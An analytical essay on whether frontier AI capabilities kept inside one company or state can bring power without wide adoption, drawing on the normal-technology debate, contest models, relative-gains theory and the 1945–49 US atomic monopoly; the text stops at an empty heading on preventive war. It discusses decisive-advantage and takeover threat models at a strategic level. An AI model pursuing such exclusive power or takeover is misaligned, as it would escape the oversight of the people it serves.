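# Power from frontier AI capabilities that stay inside one company or state

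## The diffusion argument and the capabilities it leaves out

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to the people and organisations that use it. It usually takes much longer than the invention did, which supports a widely read argument that even very capable AI systems will change the world gradually. The argument applies less well to a capability that a single company or government keeps to itself and gains power from. States have held such capabilities before. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and intelligence agencies have read other countries' coded messages for years without those countries knowing. Frontier models, the AI models among the most capable at a given time, released or not, could also give their holders this kind of power.

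Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the diffusion argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, over decades. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They call their forecast a median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

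In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because a long causal chain lies between a more capable model and a changed society. They say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. The rapid advances in AI since 2025 therefore do not by themselves count against their argument.

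### Three stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, and innovation is building products and applications on top of those methods. The last stage combines adoption, the decision of a person or organisation to use the technology, with diffusion, the wider social process through which adoption rises. Adoption means using the technology in one's work, not just having access to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology* use the language model as the example of invention and an AI code editor as the example of innovation. The slides split the final stage into early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and norms change around the technology.

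Different factors slow each stage. In invention, researchers herd around popular ideas, and the field sidelined neural networks for decades before they became its foundation. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this stage, and hold that their argument would stand even if progress in methods sped up by any amount.

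"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a "capability-reliability gap" slows innovation, because a system can be able to do a task and still fail too often to be useful. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the technology. That took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand testing only gradually. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, or in each firm for complex tasks.

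Most of the evidence concerns adoption. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly 40 years passed before electric power showed up clearly in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned entire factories around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. More recently, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis. Such failures make hospitals and their regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that caution to last.

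Early figures for generative AI fit the same pattern. A survey found that 40% of US adults were using it in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, and it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. According to the 2025 guide, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These numbers have surely changed since, but they illustrate the gap between access and use, which seems to be the hardest part of the argument to dispute.

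Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption leaves institutions time to adapt, and they describe several mechanisms. Organisations try a system on minor jobs before they trust it with important ones, so a badly behaved system tends to fail where it does little harm. Regulators can write rules as they watch a technology spread. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs on trading such as circuit breakers. Weak versions of a danger also arrive before strong ones. In a debate with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan compared this to an immune system, because a society that meets weak models first can build defences that grow along with the models. He granted that a society that first encounters a very strong model is in a much tougher situation.

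### Effects that need only one holder

The diffusion argument concerns effects that grow with the number of users. A dishwasher saves one household half an hour a day, but the effect on a country is noticeable only when millions of households own one. The argument leaves out capabilities that work in full for one holder from the first day, as a secretly copied key to a neighbour's house does. Handing out more copies of the key doesn't let that person do anything more, and it makes the neighbour more likely to hear of it and change the lock.

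The total effect of a technology like the dishwasher is roughly the number of adopters multiplied by the average gain to each, so it grows slowly when adoption is slow. The key needs only one adopter, so limits on the speed of diffusion don't slow it down, and the size of its effect depends on what is behind the door.

The diffusion argument leaves out cases like the key when it moves from deployment to diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and conclude that the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to AI's impact. The premise is reasonable, since a model that nobody runs does nothing. But a single party can deploy a model without any diffusion, as when a developer runs its own model to search other people's software for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 guide that "deployment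 is not diffusion", meaning that hundreds of millions of people can have a tool and barely use it. The distinction also applies to a tool that one organisation uses to great effect and nobody else has.

The usual measures of AI progress would probably miss a large gain by one company or state that kept a capability to itself. Narayanan's slides pair each stage with a metric: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies for products (experiments that compare people given a tool with people not given it), surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. Benchmarks and uplift studies require access to the model, which outsiders may not have. Surveys count users, and economic indicators add up the output of millions of people, so a single holder's gain might not show up in either.

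Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which set off no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. They list concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, but expect it to come from the ordinary course of capitalism. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also grant that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, and they rest their case about misuse on other grounds. The gap in their argument is therefore narrower than it first looks. It covers exclusive capabilities held by a lawful company, or by a government acting outside open war, and the holder need not be an attacker in the usual sense.

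Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came close to this point in her debate with Narayanan. She drew on the distinction in logic between a universal quantifier, which makes a claim about every member of a group, and an existential quantifier, which makes a claim about at least one. She saw the diffusion argument as answering the universal question of when AI will have reached every job, a date set by the most conservative adopters in law or medicine. She was asking the existential question of where the first explosive consequences will appear. She worried most about a period in which AI companies apply their models almost exclusively to further AI research, so that the rest of the world feels little effect until late and then feels it suddenly.

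Narayanan replied that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual. This is consistent with everything above as an answer to the universal question, but it does not settle the existential one. He also doubted that an AI could stay good at running a company, since if one copy has the skill, it is hard to see what advantage it would have over everyone else attempting the same thing. He is right if everyone else can get a copy, but they may not be able to, so this argument does not settle the existential question either.

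His better reply was that secrecy limits capability. He argued that much of an AI system's learning has to happen through deployment, so a company that only uses its model internally will not get the flexible, robust system Cotra feared. This is persuasive for driving or planning a wedding, where the lessons come from real people and real mistakes. It seems much weaker where a computer can check the answer. AlphaZero needed little more than the rules and enough computing power to learn chess. Mathematics and the search for software flaws resemble chess in this respect more than they resemble driving, so capabilities in those fields could mature without outside deployment. Some of these capabilities also matter a good deal to security.

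Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that outsiders had full transparency into AI companies and saw them rapidly deferring to AI systems across broad areas, with the systems acting as team leads, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Both supported measures to make such information available, and Cotra noted that outsiders ordinarily get little of it.

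### Three ways a capability can fail to spread

A technology can spread slowly because people choose not to use it or because they cannot get it. Narayanan and Kapoor write almost entirely about the first case. In their guide, they treat access as a problem that AI has largely solved, since a developer can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users at once. Rivals who have access but don't use it remain on a roughly equal footing, because any of them can start when the need becomes pressing. Denying some of them access makes that footing unequal, and this can happen in three ways.

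Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work. Most developers do some of this with models they also sell, but the relevant case here is a model that no outsider can use. Diffusion then stops after invention, with no product and no customers, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Any advantage it brings goes to a single organisation, which can also use the model to help build its successor.

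Under restricted access, a developer supplies the model only to chosen organisations or governments. Outsiders usually know about the model and can argue over who should have it. Several parties hold the capability, but the developer, or a government with influence over the developer, chooses them, and that power may be worth as much as the model. A restricted release can also serve the public, for instance by letting defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Whether it does depends on who gets access and how long the restriction lasts.

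The remaining possibility is a withheld result, meaning a discovery made with AI that its holder does not publish, such as a software flaw or a weakness in a mathematical method. The model can be public. Adoption figures are most misleading here, because millions of people may use a model every day while one user keeps secret the most valuable thing anyone has found with it. Anyone else with the same model could in principle end this exclusivity by repeating the discovery, but that may take a large computing budget, rare expertise, or just the idea of looking in the right place.

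These forms can overlap. For example, a company could use an unreleased model to find a flaw and tell only one government about it. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A law that forced developers to open their models to all customers would end restricted access, but developers could still withhold results.

### Five questions for each case

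Whether exclusive capabilities bring power without adoption has to be judged from particular cases. Comparing historical cases with recent ones requires asking the same questions about each.

1. Who held the capability? The holder may be a government, a company, or a small group inside either, and the people who formally own a secret are not always the ones who can act on it.
2. How long did the exclusivity period last? This is the time between one party's gaining a capability and the first rival's matching it. The holder often does not know when it has ended.
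3. What ended it? A rival may have got there independently, or through a leak or theft. The holder may have published or sold the capability. Sometimes the targets changed their defences and made it worthless before anyone had matched it.
4. What power did it bring? Knowing something that others do not is different from being able to make them act differently, and the power has to be visible in some outcome, such as money, a military result or a concession. How the holder's position changed compared with its rivals' matters here as well as how much better off it became.
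5. How many people or organisations had to adopt the capability for that power to exist?

The last question bears most directly on the diffusion argument. If a capability brought great power and only its holder had to use it, then slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. If the holder first had to reorganise an army or win over thousands of customers, then much of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe applied to the monopolist too, and others had time to notice. Answers in between are likely, because even a secret that one person discovers usually takes a staff to exploit, and the staff needs time to learn how.

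The historical record is biased, and the bias is hard to correct. Historians can study only the secrets that came out, so the longest exclusivity periods may be missing. People also forget the many secret advantages that came to nothing, which makes exclusive capabilities look more powerful than they typically are.

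## Relative and absolute gains in contests for power

A party makes an absolute gain when it becomes better off than it was before, and a relative gain when its position improves compared with its rivals'. Economic growth consists of absolute gains. A farmer with a tractor harvests more whether or not the neighbours have tractors too. But when an army buys tanks, its chance of winning still depends on how many the enemy has. The spread of a technology tends to raise growth, but in a contest it removes the first owner's advantage.

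### The contest success function

Economists study such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, the competition for privileges such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits and even sibling rivalry. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then A wins with probability

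a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Hirshleifer calls m the "mass effect parameter". It sets how much a lead counts, as these values of A's chance of winning show:

| A's strength compared with B's | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% greater | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| Twice as great | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Five times as great | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the two sides start equal and A doubles its strength. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% if m is 1, and to 89% if m is 3. If B then doubles its strength too, A's chance returns to 50%, even though both sides are stronger than before.

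The value of m depends on the contest. It is probably low for companies selling chatbots, since customers have different tastes and some will still buy the second-best product. It may be very high in a race to find and use a software flaw before the other side repairs it. Nobody seems to have measured m for any contest between AI developers, so the formula is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting who wins.

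Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths rather than their ratio. A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(k(b − a))), where k has the same role as m. The two formulas give different results when both sides grow by the same factor. If k is 0.04, A's strength is 100 and B's is 50, A has an 88% chance of winning, which rises to 98% if both sides double. Under Tullock's formula, doubling both sides would not change A's chance. A technology that spreads evenly could therefore preserve or even enlarge a leader's advantage, and only a spread that lets the weaker side catch up is sure to reduce it.

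Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information. He preferred the difference formula where the weaker side has places to hide, information is imperfect and the victor tires. In one of his examples using the difference formula, a side that commits nothing still keeps about 7% of the prize. Contests over secret capabilities seem closer to the conditions for the difference formula, which is some reason to doubt that a lead would leave rivals with nothing.

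### When states fear a rival's gains

Scholars of international relations have long argued over how much states care about relative gains. Liberal institutionalists, such as Robert Keohane, held that states mainly want absolute gains and that the chief obstacle to cooperation is cheating. They relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay critical of the debate, gives a version in which each player loses 5 per round if both betray and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, each loses 15 through mutual betrayal but only 3 through mutual cooperation, so players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate.

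*Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) gave the reply of the realists, who see international politics as a struggle for security. No world government protects a state from attack, so a partner that gains more from an arrangement may later be a stronger enemy. Grieco writes, in a passage quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that favours its partners, even if it would bring the state "large absolute gains". An AI developer faces a similar choice when a competitor asks to buy access to its best model. The sale brings in revenue, but the competitor may use the model to speed up its own research and close the gap. A government deciding whether its companies may supply a foreign state faces the same problem, with more at stake.

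Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked when this fear makes sense. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that states differ in what they want. Powell instead explained the fear by the constraints states face, much as economists explain why a monopolist and a firm with many competitors behave differently though both want profit. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but a state that pulls ahead can use force against the one behind. When the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make it worthwhile, a relative loss now can become an absolute loss later, and cooperation breaks down. When those losses are too large, no state can exploit a lead by force, and states can accept unequal gains.

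Two AI developers in the same country mostly fall under the second case. Courts and police make force a poor option, so a developer that sells to a competitor risks nothing worse than losing customers. States are harder to place. War between nuclear powers would be ruinous, which should make relative gains matter less. But *What explains increasing risk of military conflict* (Fearon 2026) points to China's massive military build-up and to a plausible perception that the risk of war with the United States is growing. AI may also make break-ins to a rival's computer networks easy and hard to trace. Powell's condition could then hold for theft and sabotage even while it fails for open war.

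Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two parties, but found that the effect weakens as the number of parties grows. Suppose a deal between states A and B would give A two units and B three. If they are the only two states, A falls one unit behind its rival. If there are eight other states outside the deal, A still falls one unit behind B but gains two on each of the others. Refusing the deal would keep A from falling behind B, but A would give up its gain on the other eight.

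In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed the realist argument away instead of answering it. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not need the disputed assumptions. Mosher later argued, in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), that the result about the number of states rests on two inaccurate assumptions. This condition is therefore less well supported than Powell's, though the intuition behind it seems sound.

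Even if Snidal is right, his result is only partly reassuring about AI. He allowed that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, and only a few developers and two leading states are near the frontier. The number of competitors also depends on the contest. Dozens of companies can compete to sell an AI product, and a developer that refuses to supply one of them may just lose the customer to another supplier. Far fewer parties could compete for military superiority, and in that contest withholding a model from the main rival might be worth losing a good deal of revenue.

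### When a lead becomes decisive

The argument for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on there being another round. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes, the game changes entirely if one player can eliminate the other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough that its holder could overcome all opposition. He thought the chance of a project gaining one depended heavily on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expected that the leading project would probably finish before the next one began if the change took days or weeks, but that several projects would probably advance together if it took decades.

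A lead in AI would be decisive only if several other conditions were met. The United States did not take control of the world while it alone had the atomic bomb. The capability must be useful in the contest that decides the outcome, since a company can have the best model in the world and no means of disarming anyone. The holder must also keep the capability to itself for long enough to turn it into weapons, money or control of institutions. If a developer is six months ahead but needs two years to build factories for a new weapon, rivals will have the same capability before the weapon exists.

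Retaliation is a further obstacle. A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could destroy a rival's cities even if it were behind in every other technology. The leader would need a way to find the submarines or disable their missiles, and would have to know that it worked without being able to test it fully in advance. Enough people inside the organisation would also have to go along with the plan, unless machines could do their work, a possibility that matters particularly for coups.

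Under the contest formula, a party needs 99 times its rival's strength to have a 99% chance of winning if m is 1, and about 4.6 times if m is 3. A government considering an attack on a nuclear power would presumably want better odds than 99%. Few leads in AI are likely to meet all of these conditions. But a party can take a market from a competitor, or win a concession from a weaker state, with a much smaller lead than Bostrom had in mind.

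### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest effects come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. In his account, their benefits take decades to appear, and the countries that gain most are those that spread them widely, often because they train many ordinary engineers. He challenges the view that a state rises by dominating the newest industries and profiting from a monopoly on invention while others catch up.

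Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead between the late eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth, and he attributes its rise less to cotton textiles than to the spread of iron machinery across many trades, supported by many mechanics who could build and maintain it. In the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across far more of their industry. In the late twentieth century, Japan won large shares of the consumer electronics and memory chip markets, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because computing spread faster through the American economy and American universities trained more software engineers.

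The Japanese case is probably the most telling, because a clear prediction of the theory Ding opposes failed there. Three cases are a small sample, and countries differ in many ways besides their engineering schools. Still, his account fits the record on long-run economic power better than one based only on who invented what.

Ding's cases each last for decades and explain which economy sustains higher productivity growth, so they don't cover short, violent or covert contests. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, extends the argument to armed forces, using the example of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change militaries broadly and slowly. This is evidence against expecting AI to transform a whole army quickly. It has less bearing on a single tool that a few specialists can use, such as a method for reading an enemy's messages, which could alter a war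 without raising national productivity.

The two views are compatible because they apply to different timescales. Decades of faster growth increase the strength that a country brings to any contest, and Ding is probably right about where that growth comes from. An exclusive capability multiplies its holder's existing strength until someone else acquires it. It can decide a contest that ends before then, and the holder may keep what it won after the monopoly ends. In a contest that lasts thirty years, diffusion will usually matter more.

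### Acting before the monopoly arrives

Rivals who see a monopoly coming may act before it forms. Powell (2006) asks why states go to war when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some peaceful division would usually leave both sides better off. He argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because a rising state cannot bind itself to honour a generous bargain once it has become stronger.

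Suppose that m is 3 in the contest formula, and that A and B are equally strong and want a prize worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of it, so fighting now is worth 40 to each on average. B then learns that A will soon double its strength. After that, A could expect 71 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave B with at most 29, so B does better to fight now. A would gladly promise B 45 to prevent this, but nothing would hold A to the promise later. If m were 1, B could still hope for as much as 47 after the shift, and waiting might be the better choice. The danger of an early attack therefore grows with how decisive the rivals expect the new capability to be, rightly or wrongly.

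Sabotage takes fewer resources than war, and the leader is its likely target. Hausken (2016) describes earlier work on tournaments which found that abler competitors are sabotaged more. Sabotage is also the basis of a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, its rivals can be expected to stop it. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, and bomb data centres if those failed. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes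 the position of the major powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND noted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme calls for striking before the feared capability exists. Peter Wildeford objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the scheme has no clear line for when a state should strike, and that sabotage might only delay the leader. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably see how advanced a rival's AI is. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but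 a breakthrough in methods may leave no visible sign, and a false alarm could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that AI companies are poorly protected against spies, so states can learn a good deal about one another's projects, and that a threat can deter even when the exact line is uncertain. This is a fair answer for a project that employs thousands of people and runs for months, but it is much less convincing for a withheld result. A small team could use a public model to find a weakness in a rival's encryption, and a spy would see no unusual building or purchase. Once the team had written the method down, destroying the data centre would not deprive the team of it.

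## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States set off the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. For the roughly 49 months in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made. It knew exactly how the weapon worked and had only one serious rival to watch, but almost all its advisers misjudged how long the lead would last.

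### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, gave three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945 of how long another country would need to build one. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September that the Soviets would need 3 years for the science and 5 years of major effort for the industrial problems, or 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy.

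Many physicists gave shorter estimates, though still too long. Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five more years. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and so were less accurate. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories and that he had secured nearly all the world's known uranium, and he thought poorly of Soviet engineers. Institutional interests probably affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet one, and the Navy a late date. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a post about Gordin's book, credits the Air Force as the only institution that got the date right.

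The CIA predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb no better than Groves's critics did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's estimates from October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their estimates became more precise but less accurate with further study, and by July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

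The analysts had evidence of a large Soviet nuclear programme. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and only a nuclear programme could have needed so much calcium of that purity. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the CIA trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed too little Soviet ore for a programme of that size.

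The United States learned quickly that its monopoly was over. According to the National Security Archive, an interim network for detecting atomic tests had been operating routinely since the spring of 1949. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, less than a month after it happened, although the Soviets had not disclosed it. An atomic explosion scatters debris that a rival can detect, but a government gets no such signal when an enemy breaks its codes.

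### What shortened the monopoly and what prolonged it

Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project for years. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He passed on details of the plutonium weapon. Peter Lobner suggests that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb because of this espionage.

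Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. A Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) account of work by the historian David Holloway describes how Kurchatov suggested promising ideas at seminars and left other physicists to do the research independently. The spying therefore probably helped them avoid wrong turns more than it reduced their work. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway stresses that Soviet physicists were already strong in this field. In 1941 two of them had calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, but more slowly.

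In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had developed the bomb. Steury counts such publications, along with espionage and help from German scientists, among the Soviet advantages that the CIA overlooked when it based its timetable for the Soviet programme on the American one. He also points to the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could be made to work.

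After Hiroshima, no secrecy law could have hidden that an atomic bomb could be built. Using the bomb also shortened the American monopoly by changing Soviet priorities. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the minister in charge of the project, had asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After the bombing, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

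The main obstacle for the Soviets was a shortage of uranium. Groves's purchasing organisation controlled 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The ore available to the Soviets often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore under American control contained at least 50%. A Soviet search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Problems building the reactor that was to produce plutonium delayed the test by a further 18 months, according to Weapons and Warfare.

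Congress tried to protect the monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. It put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a class of secrets called "restricted data". Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes how the House of Representatives raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death or life imprisonment. The Act barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain did not test its own until October 1952. The Act seems unlikely to have delayed the Soviets much, since their spies had obtained the plutonium bomb design before it passed. But it may have prolonged the monopoly by delaying Britain, which with American help could perhaps have tested a bomb before the Soviet Union did.

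### The secret and the factories

Gordin notes that physicists thought the secret of the bomb was the physics, which was not especially hard, while engineers like Groves thought it was the industry. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the text of a 1946 American proposal for international control, describes a monopoly made up of stockpiles, extensive production facilities and a large group of skilled people. A spy could photograph documents about the stockpiles, facilities and people but could not take them to Moscow. Ord (2022) grades the steps to a bomb by difficulty and reserves the highest grade for those that took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

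Groves was therefore right about the bottleneck. The uranium shortage, the ruined factories and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most. As Gordin argues, Groves's mistake was to assume normal circumstances. Stalin could divert resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest and seize heavy industry from occupied countries.

Groves also relied on experts in uranium separation. An article on War on the Rocks recounts testimony by an executive of Union Carbide, which ran the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated the kind of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. He believed the Soviets would need at least ten years to build such a plant, including five to develop the fine barriers inside it. He may have been right that it was very difficult, but the Soviets first tested a plutonium bomb, which doesn't require a gas diffusion plant.

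The industrial bottleneck is also the main reason to be careful when comparing the bomb with software. The Soviets had a good description of the weapon in 1945 but took until 1949 to build one. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it, so a single leak could end a monopoly on such a model far sooner.

### A small and unready arsenal

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of the period. The counts below are from the Department of Energy (1993) and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The two counts differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but in both, most of the growth came late in the period.

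| Year | Department of Energy count | Total yield, megatons | Gartner count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes President Truman as visibly shocked when he learned on 3 April 1947 how few atomic bombs the United States had. The commission's written report left the number blank, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, gave the figure aloud, which was probably seven. None of the bombs was ready to use, because the civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up and the military had not finished training replacements.

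The Air Force could not easily have delivered more bombs. In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey reports that it had only 30 to 35 suitable bombers from 1946 until mid-1948, and that they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and half the simulated bombs fell more than 10,100 feet away, outside the effective radius of a Hiroshima-sized weapon.

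The monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought in 1948 that it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They did not believe that atomic bombing alone would win, so they expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry, and then raise an army to fight its way back. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) puts the number of bombs thought necessary to defeat the Soviet Union at 400, more than twice the Department of Energy's count for 1949.

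### Soviet conduct and the Berlin blockade

Stalin feared the bomb more than he admitted. In public he said that atomic bombs frightened people with weak nerves, but in private he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power. He also avoided several confrontations. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, and withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 after a short delay. The bomb may have contributed to this caution, but the loss of some 26 million Soviet lives in the last war also gave him reason to avoid another.

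The hardest test of the American monopoly came in June 1948, when the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany as they prepared to create a West German state. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and waterways to the Western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and the Western powers supplied the sectors by air. The monopoly had not prevented a direct challenge, but the Soviets chose not to jam the radars the airlift depended on, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes. They also let much of the city's trade with the Soviet zone continue. In May 1949 Stalin ended the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state, and the Soviets soon confirmed Western access to the city.

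Avey explains this mixture of defiance and restraint by the drawbacks of using nuclear weapons. A strike can destroy what the attacker wants, harm its friends, or persuade more countries to build bombs. A state without the bomb can therefore challenge one that has it, as long as it doesn't threaten its opponent enough to make a strike worthwhile. A non-nuclear state with a powerful army has to be especially careful, because its opponent has more to fear from it and more to gain from a strike. Soviet behaviour in Berlin fits this explanation well, though Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions in the crisis.

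The American government made one weak attempt to use the monopoly as a threat, by sending 60 B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, which the Soviets probably knew, and Soviet conduct did not change.

Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force but less willing to compromise, because it feared seeming weak. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate him. The United States therefore seems to have gained some Soviet caution but few concessions. Its gain relative to the Soviet Union was much smaller than a comparison of their weapons would suggest.

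### The case for preventive war

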